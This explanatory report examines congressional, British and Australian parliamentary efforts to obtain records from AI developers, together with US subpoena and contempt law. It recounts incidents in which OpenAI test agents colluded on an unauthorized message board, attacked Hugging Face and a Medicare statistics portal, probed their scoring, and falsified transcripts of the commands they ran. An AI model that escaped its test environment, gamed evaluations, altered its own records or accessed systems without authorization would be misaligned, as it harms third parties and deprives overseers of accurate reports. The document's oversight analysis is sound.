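| September 10 | Sen. Chris Van Hollen (D) | Information for federal cybersecurity agencies to assess OpenAI's models | Immediately |

The briefing request, released by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), was the most modest. Ogles and Ramirez asked how OpenAI secured and monitored its tests, and why it seemingly had not noticed the agents' activity in real time. Senators also wrote to the administration in August, asking how it judged the national security risks of frontier models and what legal authority it would use to restrict them. CyberScoop reported that the recipients did not immediately respond.

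### Casar's request for the logs

Casar called for a hearing in July, according to Common Dreams' *Casar Demands Hearing After OpenAI Model Goes 'Full Cybercriminal' on Another Firm*. As a member of the minority, he could not schedule one, so he wrote a letter. Stanciuc (2026), in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*, noted that putting AI executives under oath depended on the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson.

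Two questions in the letter published by Rep. Casar's office (2026) concerned OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its safety framework. Casar and his colleagues first asked how OpenAI had classified the models involved, when and by whom, and whether the required safeguards were in place before the test began. A dated classification record would answer much of this question. The second question concerned a model from February 2026 that OpenAI considered high-risk for cybersecurity. According to the letter, OpenAI had not applied some of the framework's safeguards to that model, on the grounds that it could not act independently over long periods. The lawmakers asked what OpenAI would do now that its models clearly could.

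OpenAI replied on August 31, a week late. It referred Casar to a conference talk, a blog post, an outside assessment, and technical reports from Hugging Face and the software company JFrog. In his follow-up letter, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient because it did not include the logs. He listed nine questions OpenAI had not answered, including how often its models had reached the internet without authorization, whether monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests, how OpenAI had classified the models, and what happened to the data the models took. In a footnote to its reply, OpenAI acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" but did not describe or count them.

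Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported that OpenAI had provided some of the logs. Casar wrote in his letter that OpenAI had failed to release them. His letter is better evidence on this point because he received the reply.

Some of what Casar wanted was unreasonable, or at least hard to provide. Raw logs of a cyberattack may contain stolen data, passwords and details of unfixed flaws, so OpenAI had a plausible reason not to publish them, though it could have offered a private inspection. Casar also wanted a commitment to guardrails that would guarantee no recurrence, which no engineer could honestly give. But security is a less plausible reason for withholding the number of earlier escapes or the date of a classification.

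Anthropic received a similar letter the same day about three incidents of its own and also replied without providing logs. According to Rep. Casar's office in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), Anthropic did not say how often the models it uses internally had acted outside their limits in the past year. Anthropic did say that the safeguards on its public products "would have prevented the behavior identified in these three incidents." Casar objected that no outsider could evaluate this claim without the logs.

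### Six days inside OpenAI

The most detailed outside evidence came from two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI and published their assessment on August 26. METR did not accept payment from OpenAI for the work, according to MeriTalk.

The reviewers found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 then took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test scored them, rather than to steal the answers. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had in places made it look as though they had run different commands from the ones they ran, though METR considered this small-scale.

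The reviewers could not establish when OpenAI learned what its agents were doing, and they did not review the company's investigation of the incident. They concentrated on July 7 to 13. Casar wrote that OpenAI let them investigate only the period from June 26 to July 13, and that they could not see all of the models' output. The assessment therefore missed the agents' earlier use of message boards, which began in May, and the continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after July 13. The reviewers also used AI in their analysis and could not rule out errors in it.

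Hawley added that the reviewers could not query the internal model involved in 95% of the attack activity. That would have prevented them from testing how it behaved under different conditions. METR left open whether the incident was part of a broader pattern.

The assessment is strong evidence of what many agents did in one week, but much weaker evidence of what OpenAI's managers knew. The two sides disagree about who set these limits and why. Blumenthal cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms, and asked the company whether it had denied the reviewers any information they requested. Hawley requested the agreements governing the reviewers' work, which would probably settle part of the dispute.

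### The Senate's questions and OpenAI's response

Hawley's letter carried more weight than Casar's because Hawley chaired a subcommittee and belonged to the majority party. He said new evidence had prompted the investigation, and he called OpenAI "reckless" for continuing its tests after detecting rogue behavior. *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach* (Solender and Curi, 2026) traced the investigation to the findings in OpenAI's own report. The company's voluntary disclosure therefore helped bring about a more demanding request, which may discourage other developers from publishing as much.

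Hawley asked for internal policies, training materials, source code, logs, communications and incident records, as well as answers to questions. According to Casar's letter, OpenAI's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and July 5, and the tests continued both times. Records of who saw those alerts would be far more useful to the subcommittee than the source code, which few Senate offices could analyze.

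OpenAI's account of its cooperation is more favorable. In July, the company told Fortune (2026) that it was conducting a thorough review with external advisers, overseen by its Safety and Security Committee, and would publish a technical report, which it did on August 26. When the senators wrote in September, a spokesperson said that OpenAI had "conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report" on what happened and how it was strengthening its practices. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) quotes the same statement, alongside Hawley's accusation that the report left out important details. OpenAI had redacted parts of the report, including details about the main model.

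OpenAI deserves credit for letting outsiders in at all and for publishing findings that made it look bad. But a company that decides what to release can publish a great deal and still avoid the most damaging question, which in this case was why the tests continued.

Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on September 30. Hawley said Altman had declined an invitation to testify (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). By not testifying, Altman avoided difficult questions in public, and the senators heard about his company's failure mostly from outside experts, including METR's president, Chris Painter. Painter urged companies and the government to tell the public more about incidents, and several senators agreed. The hearing ended without agreement on next steps (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI'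 Incident*).

It is unclear whether OpenAI answered Hawley's questions by October 1 or Blumenthal's by September 24, or gave the federal agencies the information Van Hollen wanted. Mother Jones had thought OpenAI was unlikely to comply fully with Hawley's request, given how it had handled Casar's. Hawley will lose his chairmanship when Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027, and a new chair could drop the inquiry or pursue it with a subpoena.

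Other investigators moved faster. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on October 1, the day Hawley's answers were due, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic two weeks later. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate controls and misled the public, as TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı* reported.

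### Could anyone check the answers?

Suppose OpenAI answered every question Hawley asked. Some answers would be much easier to check than others.

He asked for a complete, timestamped timeline of the incident. Much of this can be checked against records held by Hugging Face and the other affected services. If OpenAI claimed that it had contained the agents by a certain hour, a later entry in another company's log would disprove it. Some agents had falsified transcripts, so the subcommittee should ask which of OpenAI's logs the agents could alter and rely on the others. Events entirely within OpenAI would remain harder to verify.

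Hawley also asked why OpenAI kept testing after it saw evidence of rogue activity. An executive could give a plausible reason, such as a belief that the problem was minor, and nobody could disprove it from the answer alone. Prosecuting the answer as a false statement would also be difficult, because a prosecutor would have to show that the executive had believed something else. However, the subcommittee could ask who received the June 27 and July 5 alerts, what they wrote to colleagues, and who approved the next test. Messages from those days would show whether anyone had described the problem as minor.

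The hardest answer to verify would be a list of every incident since OpenAI's founding in which its agents compromised test environments or outside systems. Confirming every incident on the list would not prove that none had been left out. Outsiders can sometimes catch an omission. Blumenthal's letter describes nearly 20,000 posts by agents on an abandoned German website, which outside researchers found. They are less likely to notice an incident that never left OpenAI's servers.

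California's lawsuit suggests how far a company's public count of incidents could fall below its internal count. According to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, citing NBC News, the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. OpenAI may dispute what counts as losing control, so the subcommittee should define an incident before asking for the number, and should also request the internal records from which OpenAI counted.

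## Subpoenas and contempt of Congress

Although Hawley chaired a subcommittee, OpenAI had no legal obligation to answer his questions. A subpoena for the same records would have been legally binding if it met conditions the Supreme Court has developed since the 1920s.

### What makes a subpoena valid

The leading case on Congress's implied power to investigate is *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927). The Senate was investigating whether Attorney General Harry Daugherty had neglected to prosecute corruption. When his brother Mally, an Ohio banker, refused to testify, the Senate sent an officer to arrest him. The Supreme Court sided with the Senate, reasoning that legislators can't write sensible laws about conditions they don't understand, and that people who hold the facts often won't volunteer them.

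A committee can subpoena records only if its investigation has a legislative purpose, the full House or Senate has given the committee authority over the subject, and the records are pertinent to that subject. Suppose the Senate Commerce Committee subpoenas the chief executive of Larkfield AI, the invented company from the earlier example, for the company's dated test log, its self-replication results and its safety chief's approval of the release.

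Legislative purpose is the easiest condition to meet. The committee needs a subject on which Congress could pass a law, but it does not need a bill. In *Barenblatt v. United States* (1959), the Court said that the power to investigate reaches as far as the power to legislate and spend. Larkfield sells its models across state lines, so Congress could require it to test them and report the results. Congress would want to know whether companies keep voluntary promises before deciding whether to make them compulsory, so the inquiry has a legislative purpose even if Larkfield objects that it broke no law because none required its promise. The inquiry would also be valid if the committee found nothing wrong and wrote no bill, because *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975) held that a valid inquiry needs no "predictable end result".

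A committee's authority to demand information depends on its jurisdiction. Larkfield would struggle to argue that AI testing falls outside a jurisdiction covering commerce, science and technical standards. In *United States v. Rumely* (1953), the Supreme Court upheld an appeals court's reversal of the conviction of a man who refused to tell a House committee who bought his organization's political books. The House had authorized the committee to study lobbying, and the Court read "lobbying" narrowly, so that it did not cover selling books to the public. Hawley's disaster-management subcommittee might face a similar objection, though a cyberattack fits under homeland security more easily than most AI subjects do.

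To show pertinence, a committee must make clear what it is investigating and how its questions relate to that subject. John Watkins, a union organizer, answered a House committee's questions about himself but refused to name people who had left the Communist movement. In *Watkins v. United States* (1957), the Court overturned his conviction because the committee had never made its subject clear, so he could not tell which questions he had to answer. Lloyd Barenblatt, a former college instructor, lost his case two years later because the committee had made the connection plain. The Commerce Committee could meet this requirement by telling Larkfield that it is considering a law on testing before release and that the three records would show whether and when the company tested. It would have more trouble connecting that purpose with a demand for all of Larkfield's source code.

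The Supreme Court also warned in *Watkins* that Congress has no power "to expose for the sake of exposure". A developer could support this objection by quoting members' many hostile remarks, but courts have given such remarks little weight. In *De la Torre v. Cassidy*, the former head of Steward Health Care, a bankrupt hospital chain, claimed that senators wanted to "publicly humiliate and degrade" him. Judge Patricia Millett (2026) rejected the argument, writing that even if they did, their motives did not affect the legitimacy of an inquiry into why a national health system had collapsed.

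The objection could still succeed against a committee that tried to decide whether a developer had committed a crime or owed someone damages, without considering any possible legislation. The Supreme Court ruled for a witness on roughly that ground in *Kilbourn v. Thompson* (1881), after the House investigated a private bankruptcy that was already before the courts. A committee can usually avoid the problem by stating its legislative purpose in writing before the dispute begins.

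### Who can issue one

House rules let a committee or subcommittee issue a subpoena by majority vote, and let a full committee delegate the power to its chair, as most have done. Senate rules give subpoena power to the standing committees, and each committee decides how to use it. Some require a vote or the agreement of the senior minority member.

The Senate Homeland Security Committee changed its rules in the current Congress so that its chair can issue subpoenas alone. *Democrats Win Big* (2026), a client note from the law firm Wiley, reports that the chair, Rand Paul, has used this power. The note predicts that the Democrats will keep the rule. Hawley is investigating OpenAI through one of the committee's subcommittees, so the next chair could subpoena the company without a committee vote.

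A member of the minority cannot issue a subpoena because the minority lacks the votes and does not hold the chair, so Casar could only ask OpenAI for its logs. Minority members can propose a subpoena at a committee meeting, but the majority can usually vote the motion down or set it aside. Such motions occasionally pass, as in July 2025, when three Republicans on a House Oversight subcommittee joined Democrats to subpoena the Justice Department's files on Jeffrey Epstein.

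### Democrats take over in January 2027

Democrats won both chambers on November 3, 2026, and will take control of the committees when the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Lau and colleagues put their majorities at 259 to 173 or better in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. President Trump can veto their AI bills, but committees can issue subpoenas without his signature or the other chamber's consent.

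Much of what senior Democrats have said about technology companies concerns the administration rather than safety promises. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects statements by members of Congress through December 1, and many of the recent ones are about Nvidia's chip sales to China and Trump's role in reinstating its chief executive. Robert Garcia, who is in line to chair House Oversight, said businesses that had allegedly gained from ties to Trump's family would have "no choice but to respond to our questions", according to Common Dreams' *Incoming House Oversight Chair Has Two Words for 'Trump Crime Family'*. The same article quotes a Punchbowl News forecast that Democrats will also want to question OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei about their AI products.

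Casar was more direct, saying that the chief executives of AI companies "should be called to testify under oath", according to Arab News' *Silicon Valley faces Democratic reckoning after betting on Trump*. But the Congressional Progressive Caucus, which he chairs, has no subpoena power.

The most relevant plans come from the committees that would write AI law. Maria Cantwell, in line to chair Senate Commerce, wants enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules*. A committee considering such a bill could easily show why it needed a developer's test records. House Democratic committee leaders have also asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. The companies can decline for now, but in January the same leaders could start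 issuing subpoenas for the incident records.

A House subpoena expires with the Congress that issued it, because every seat is up for election at once and the new House is legally a new body. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, said so in *Committee on the Judiciary v. Miers* (2008). If a House committee issued a subpoena to a developer in December 2026, its successor would have to issue a new one in January. Only about a third of senators face election at a time, so courts treat the Senate as a continuing body whose subpoenas can outlast a Congress. A new Senate majority may still withdraw them.

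A person who defies a congressional subpoena can still be convicted after that Congress ends. In April 2022, the House voted to hold Peter Navarro, a former Trump adviser, in contempt for defying a subpoena about the January 6 attack on the Capitol. A jury convicted him in September 2023, after that Congress had ended, according to *United States v. Navarro* (Millett, 2026).

### What Congress can do after a refusal

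A company that objects to a subpoena usually cannot ask a court to cancel it, because the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects members of Congress from lawsuits over their legislative acts, including issuing subpoenas. Ralph de la Torre, the Steward executive, sued after the health committee voted 20–0 (Crowell & Moring, *The Risky Fifth*) to hold him in contempt, but the courts dismissed his case. To get a judge's opinion, a company generally has to refuse the subpoena and defend itself when Congress tries to enforce it. Most companies cannot endure the bad publicity, according to Law360's *Rare Subpoena Case May Impact Congressional Investigations* (2016). This gives committees a good deal of leverage even though the formal remedies are slow.

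Garvey (2017), in *Congress's Contempt Power and the Enforcement of Congressional Subpoenas*, explains that Congress may use contempt to make someone comply, to punish them, or to remove an obstruction. Only some of the available routes produce records:

| Route | Penalty | Who controls it | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal referral (2 U.S.C. 192 and 194) | One to twelve months in jail and a fine | The full House or Senate refers the case, and the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute | Navarro: 19 months from subpoena to conviction, and almost three more years to the appeal ruling |
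| Senate civil suit (28 U.S.C. 1365) | A court order to comply, with fines or jail for disobeying it | The Senate decides whether to sue, and a judge decides whether to enforce the subpoena | Backpage: five and a half months from filing to the first large batch of documents |
| Detention by Congress | Custody until the witness complies, or at the latest until the session ends | The House or Senate, subject to court review | Days in theory, but neither chamber has detained a witness since the 1930s |

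To refer someone for criminal contempt, the committee reports the refusal, the full chamber votes, and its presiding officer sends the case to a federal prosecutor. Navarro served four months in prison after such a referral. The trial judge did not let him argue that he honestly believed executive privilege excused him, and the appeals court upheld the conviction. An executive who refuses on a lawyer's advice therefore takes a personal risk. But a conviction doesn't oblige anyone to hand over the documents, so a referral is of little help to a committee that needs them soon.

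Under Section 194, the prosecutor has a "duty" to take the case to a grand jury, but the Justice Department claims discretion over whether to do so. Politics can also affect a case after conviction. The Trump administration declined to defend the conviction of Steve Bannon, another Trump ally who defied the January 6 committee, according to Roll Call's *Navarro argues contempt of Congress conviction at appeals court* (2025). A Democratic committee in 2027 could not count on the Justice Department to prosecute an AI executive on good terms with the President. However, prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, so an executive who defied a subpoena in 2027 could still be charged under Trump's successor.

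A Senate civil suit is a better way to get records from a developer. The Senate votes to have its own lawyers sue, and a judge can penalize a person who disobeys the resulting order until they comply. The statute allows suits against "any natural person" but does not mention private companies, so a Senate committee would be safer addressing its subpoena to an executive. The House has no equivalent statute. It has sued anyway, mostly targeting executive branch officials, but it needed more than two years to get testimony from Don McGahn, Trump's first White House counsel.

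Detention would bypass prosecutors and the delays of a civil suit. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Contempt Power and the Enforcement of Congressional Subpoenas* says the power to detain survives "subject to practical limitations". Those limitations are severe, because the Senate would have to send its own officers to arrest an executive, find somewhere to hold that person, and defend the detention in court. Some members prefer fines, but in July 2024 the House rejected a proposal to fine Attorney General Merrick Garland $10,000 a day.

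### The Backpage case

The case of Backpage, a classified advertising website, is the best guide to how an AI developer might fight a Senate subpoena. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations wanted to know how Backpage screened its adult section for advertisements by sex traffickers. Federal law encouraged websites to police themselves but did not require it, and the subcommittee wanted to find out how well self-policing was working. A committee investigating voluntary AI commitments would ask much the same question.

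In *Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations v. Ferrer* (2016), Judge Rosemary Collyer described the dispute up to her order of August 5, 2016. The later dates come from *Backpage.com Case Key Excerpts from 2017 Appeals Court Opinion* (Bean, 2020).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 15, 2015 | The subcommittee asks Backpage for an interview |
| July 7, 2015 | It subpoenas the company for 41 categories of documents |
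| October 1, 2015 | It replaces this with a subpoena to the chief executive, Carl Ferrer, for eight categories, due October 23 |
| November 3, 2015 | It overrules Ferrer's objections |
| March 17, 2016 | The Senate votes 96–0 to sue over three of the eight categories |
| March 29, 2016 | The subcommittee asks the court to enforce them |
| August 5, 2016 | Collyer orders Ferrer to comply within ten days |
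| September 13, 2016 | The Supreme Court refuses to delay the order, and Ferrer produces about 110,000 pages |
| Late November 2016 | He produces the rest of the documents, except those he claims are privileged |
| January 10, 2017 | The subcommittee publishes its report and closes the investigation |

The first large batch of documents arrived 14 months after the first subpoena. The subcommittee spent nearly nine of those months negotiating, narrowing its demands and seeking the Senate's approval before it went to court. A committee investigating AI could save time by starting with a short list of demands, though the narrowing helped the subcommittee in court, where Collyer cited it in rejecting Ferrer's claim of unfair treatment.

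In November 2015, Ferrer's company, Backpage, gave the Senate subcommittee more than 16,800 pages, but 16,300 of them concerned its responses to law enforcement subpoenas. It had produced only 65 pages on the three subjects that later went to court, and 21 of those were already public. AI developers could similarly send Congress thousands of pages of published research and leave out the test log.

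Ferrer mainly argued that screening advertisements was an editorial decision, and that the First Amendment protected him even from having to search for the documents. Collyer accepted that a subpoena can threaten free speech and that a court should weigh the intrusion against Congress's need. But Ferrer had not identified any document that deserved protection, and she found that he had no right to refuse to search. The subcommittee had also let Backpage remove users' personal details.

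An AI company would have a stronger free speech claim if a committee demanded records of how it trains a model to discuss elections or religion, particularly if members had complained about the model's opinions. The claim would be weak for an access log or the date on which the company classified a model as dangerous. In either case, the company would need to search its files and explain which documents raise a free speech concern. A committee would be wise to exclude users' conversations unless it needs them.

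Ferrer also objected that the subpoena was too burdensome. The recipient of a subpoena must prove this, and Ferrer had never estimated how many documents the three requests covered. Backpage had no written policies on its current screening process and said it could document the process only by reviewing hundreds of employee emails. "So be it," Collyer replied. A developer with no dated record of its tests could get the same answer and then have to search its staff's messages for evidence of when the tests took place.

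The burden could be heavier for an AI company whose agents produce tens of thousands of messages, as OpenAI's did. That would justify asking for search terms, a shorter period or a private inspection. The subcommittee offered Backpage search terms and a limited list of employees, and Ferrer lost partly because he refused to consider such an arrangement.

The case has limits as a precedent. Writing for a three-judge panel, Judge David Tatel (2017) dismissed Ferrer's appeal because the subcommittee had finished its work. The panel also vacated Collyer's rulings, canceling their legal effect. Other judges may find her reasoning persuasive but do not have to follow it. Her case also involved a company suspected of making sex trafficking easier, and a developer accused of releasing a model too early might get a more sympathetic hearing. But the Supreme Court decisions she relied on still bind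 lower courts, and the Senate got most of what it wanted before the panel vacated her rulings.

### Which privileges Congress has to accept

A privilege is a legal right to withhold information. Congress must respect constitutional privileges, such as the Fifth Amendment right not to incriminate oneself. But companies do not have this right, and it seldom protects existing business records. An executive who has it must still appear and invoke it in response to specific questions, as the court held in de la Torre's case. Arnold & Porter's *D.C. Circuit Reaffirms That Congressional Witnesses Must Appear to Invoke the Fifth* (2026) notes that Anthony Fauci, the government's former top infectious disease official, had appeared and invoked the right before a Senate committee days earlier. By a two-thirds vote, a committee can seek a court order that compels the testimony and bars prosecutors from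 using it against the witness.

Attorney-client privilege is more contested because it comes from court-made common law. Committees have long treated it as something they may accept or reject. The law firm King & Spalding quotes a July 2026 letter in which the House Science Committee said common-law privileges "do not automatically limit Congress's access to information." That same month, however, Millett wrote in Navarro's case that people who receive congressional subpoenas "retain common law and constitutional privileges", repeating a phrase from the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Mazars* (2020). Her statement helps companies, but it probably does not settle whether they can withhold their lawyers' advice, because Navarro had claimed executive privilege and the court did not need to decide that question.

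The Backpage case might have settled how attorney-client privilege applies to congressional subpoenas. Ferrer first raised the privilege in court in September 2016, almost a year after his deadline, and Collyer ruled that he had lost it by failing to list the documents and his reasons for withholding them. Her rulings were later vacated, which left the question open, according to Inside Political Law (2017), a legal blog. A developer that asks a law firm to investigate an incident will probably claim privilege over the firm's report. The committee should demand a list of everything withheld and ask for the underlying logs and messages, which do not become privileged just because a lawyer has read them.

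A company cannot defeat a congressional subpoena by citing confidentiality agreements or trade secrets, although it can ask for the information to be protected. If a developer is reluctant to cooperate, a committee can also subpoena others who have the same information, such as an outside auditor or a company whose systems the agents entered. The *Democrats Win Big* note warns companies that they may be drawn into an investigation merely because they have relevant records.

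In August 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that executive privilege can cover confidential conversations between the President or certain advisers and people outside the government, if the conversations concern official presidential decisions. Congress might therefore subpoena an AI company's messages about the September accord while the White House asks the company to withhold them. Congress is unlikely to accept the executive branch's view, and even under that view, only the President can invoke the privilege. Navarro went to prison after failing to prove that Trump had invoked it for him, and a company executive who withheld such messages without the President's instruction would be taking a similar risk.

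## How parliaments outside the United States have questioned developers

The British and Australian parliaments can also order witnesses to appear and hand over documents. But in their best-known disputes with frontier developers, neither seems to have issued a formal order, and the companies answered mainly because of bad publicity.

### What a British select committee can demand

A select committee is a group of members of Parliament who examine a government department or a particular subject. The rules of the House of Commons let most of these committees send for "persons, papers and records". A committee normally invites a witness first and can issue a formal summons if the witness declines. If the witness ignores the summons, the committee can only report this to the House, which decides whether the refusal was a contempt of Parliament.

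The House can do little after that. It has not fined anyone since 1666 or jailed anyone since 1880, and it is doubtful that it still could. In practice it issues a reprimand. Dominic Cummings, who ran the Vote Leave campaign in the Brexit referendum, refused in 2018 to appear before a committee investigating disinformation. The Commons found him in contempt and admonished him in April 2019, and that July he became the prime minister's chief adviser. In 2022 the Commons Committee of Privileges proposed making it a crime to ignore a summons without a reasonable excuse, but the proposal did not become law before the 2024 election.

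A summons works best on people who are in Britain and worry about their reputation. In July 2011 Rupert Murdoch put off a committee investigating phone hacking at one of his newspapers, but appeared within days of receiving a summons. Mark Zuckerberg stayed abroad and declined the disinformation committee's repeated invitations, and Facebook sent other executives.

The same committee had more success in November 2018, when the founder of Six4Three, an American app developer that was suing Facebook, visited London. Under threat of contempt, he handed over internal Facebook documents that a California court had sealed, and the committee published about 250 pages of them. A committee can therefore sometimes get a foreign company's records from someone else who has a copy. It would not have to rely on such a chance with Google DeepMind, because the company has its headquarters in London.

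### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

In an open letter released on August 29, 2025 by the campaign group PauseAI UK, sixty British parliamentarians from several parties accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. They signed as individuals rather than as a committee, so the letter had no more legal force than Casar's letters to OpenAI.

The letter cited Google's promises to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks, and to explain what role outsiders such as governments played in assessing them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025. Twenty-two days later, it published a model card, its version of a system card, which had only a brief section on safety. A fuller report on tests for dangerous capabilities followed on April 28, 34 days after the release. That report mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

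Google had said in April that the March version was experimental and that a safety report would come with the full launch. The signatories replied that the public could already use the model, even if Google called it experimental. In response to the letter, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company was keeping its public commitments, including the Seoul ones, and that its models went through rigorous safety checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute. Google also told TIME that it had given the institute the model only after releasing it.

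It is hard to prove that Google broke its promise by publishing late, because the Seoul text sets no deadline for a safety report. The signatories seem to have recognized the problem. They asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to say when it would publish future reports, and to name the governments and outside testers involved. The complaint about unnamed testers is stronger, since Google had promised to explain how outsiders were involved and its report included almost no information about this.

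A select committee could have summoned a DeepMind executive in London and asked for the dated test results. The AI Security Institute had less leverage. It has no statutory power, and developers work with it voluntarily, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*.

### What an Australian committee can demand

Australia's Constitution gave both houses of its Parliament the powers that the House of Commons had in 1901, and the Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987 capped the penalties for contempt. A house can jail a person for up to six months, fine a person up to A$5,000, or fine a company up to A$25,000. It can do this without a prosecutor, whereas Congress needs one for criminal contempt. Committees can summon witnesses and documents if the houses have given them that power, but only a house can punish a refusal. Australia's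 House of Representatives last jailed anyone in 1955, when it sent a newspaper owner and a journalist to prison for three months.

These penalties would not deter a large AI company. The maximum corporate fine was worth about US$17,400 at the October 2026 exchange rate. OpenAI said that month that it was spending more than US$500,000 a day reviewing its agents' past behavior, so the fine would have covered less than an hour of that work. A summons also probably can't be enforced against an executive who stays outside Australia.

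After an eight-month inquiry, an Australian Senate committee on AI complained in 2024 of developers' "disappointing avoidance of this committee's questions" about general-purpose models, according to TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk*.

A Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, with twelve members from both houses, followed in August 2026. The opposition had proposed it, and Hastie, Duniam and Violi (2026) welcomed the government's support on August 20 in *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*. By then OpenAI had known for at least eight days that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government website, but had not told the government.

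### The Medicare portal

Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and a separate website where researchers can look up aggregate Medicare statistics. Early on June 19, 2026, Australian time (June 18 in the United States), an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, then turned to the Medicare statistics site, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

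After the site rejected some of its requests, the agent found that it could make the server run instructions sent through the public search interface, without a password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact relatively minor.

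OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing old training and test runs after the Hugging Face attack, and its security team had documented it by August 12. The company told Services Australia on September 10, in an email to an inbox for security tips from the public. Nobody at the agency noticed the email until the following afternoon, and staff took until September 15 to confirm the flaw. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. The government caused some of the delay, but much less than OpenAI did.

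OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It had a chance to tell the government earlier, because Marles met Sam Altman about a week before the formal notice arrived, as HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reported. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on September 24.

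### The hearing in Sydney

Within days, the head of the inquiry said that Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been "called to appear", in the words of AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026). Neither came. Anthropic asked for another date, according to Stan's *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia’s Senate inquiry on AI* (2026). SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reported that OpenAI apologized publicly and offered its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, instead. Altman seems to have faced no penalty for declining, which suggests that the committee had invited him rather than summoned him.

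Kwon appeared on October 6 and opened with another apology. He conceded that OpenAI's response "was not good enough" and that it should have told the affected parties much sooner, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts first, but had learned that it was better to give notice with partial information. Asked why the company had not gone directly to ministers, he said its staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts. He told the committee that this was also a mistake, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

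Kwon's most useful concession was that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. He also said that OpenAI had found no Australian incidents beyond those already public. The committee had no obvious way to check this claim, which depended on OpenAI's search of its own records. That search went back only to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*.

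On September 24, ministers described one breach and normal visits to three other government sites. By the hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state sites, some of it non-public. The company had also notified more than 100 organizations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

OpenAI had also changed its practices. Kwon said the company now monitored models in real time during tests, with an alarm if they used the internet in ways they were not meant to. It had told the government of New South Wales within 48 hours about another hack the previous week, which is far better than the four weeks or more it took over Medicare. Outsiders can check the 48-hour figure because New South Wales knows when the notice arrived.

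Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, testified by video link that the company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorized access to Australian government systems. Orr and Kwon both said they would welcome a law requiring companies to report such incidents. The two companies acknowledged that they could currently decide for themselves whether to tell anyone, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

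### What became public afterward

OpenAI gave technical information to the organizations its agents had affected, but press accounts of the hearing mention no logs and identify the model only as an unreleased internal one. The public therefore had OpenAI's description of the agent's actions without the records needed to check it.

The fullest documents came from the Australian government. On November 23, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman, the minister responsible for Services Australia tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Information Age used them to reconstruct who knew what and when. They also show that officials worried OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready. The documents are good evidence of what OpenAI told officials, but not of what its staff discussed among themselves between August 12 and September 10.

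No one appears likely to face punishment. Marles said in September that the breach raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken the law. HeadTopics later reported that the agent had broken no current law, and that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The lack of an investigation doesn't establish that the access was legal.

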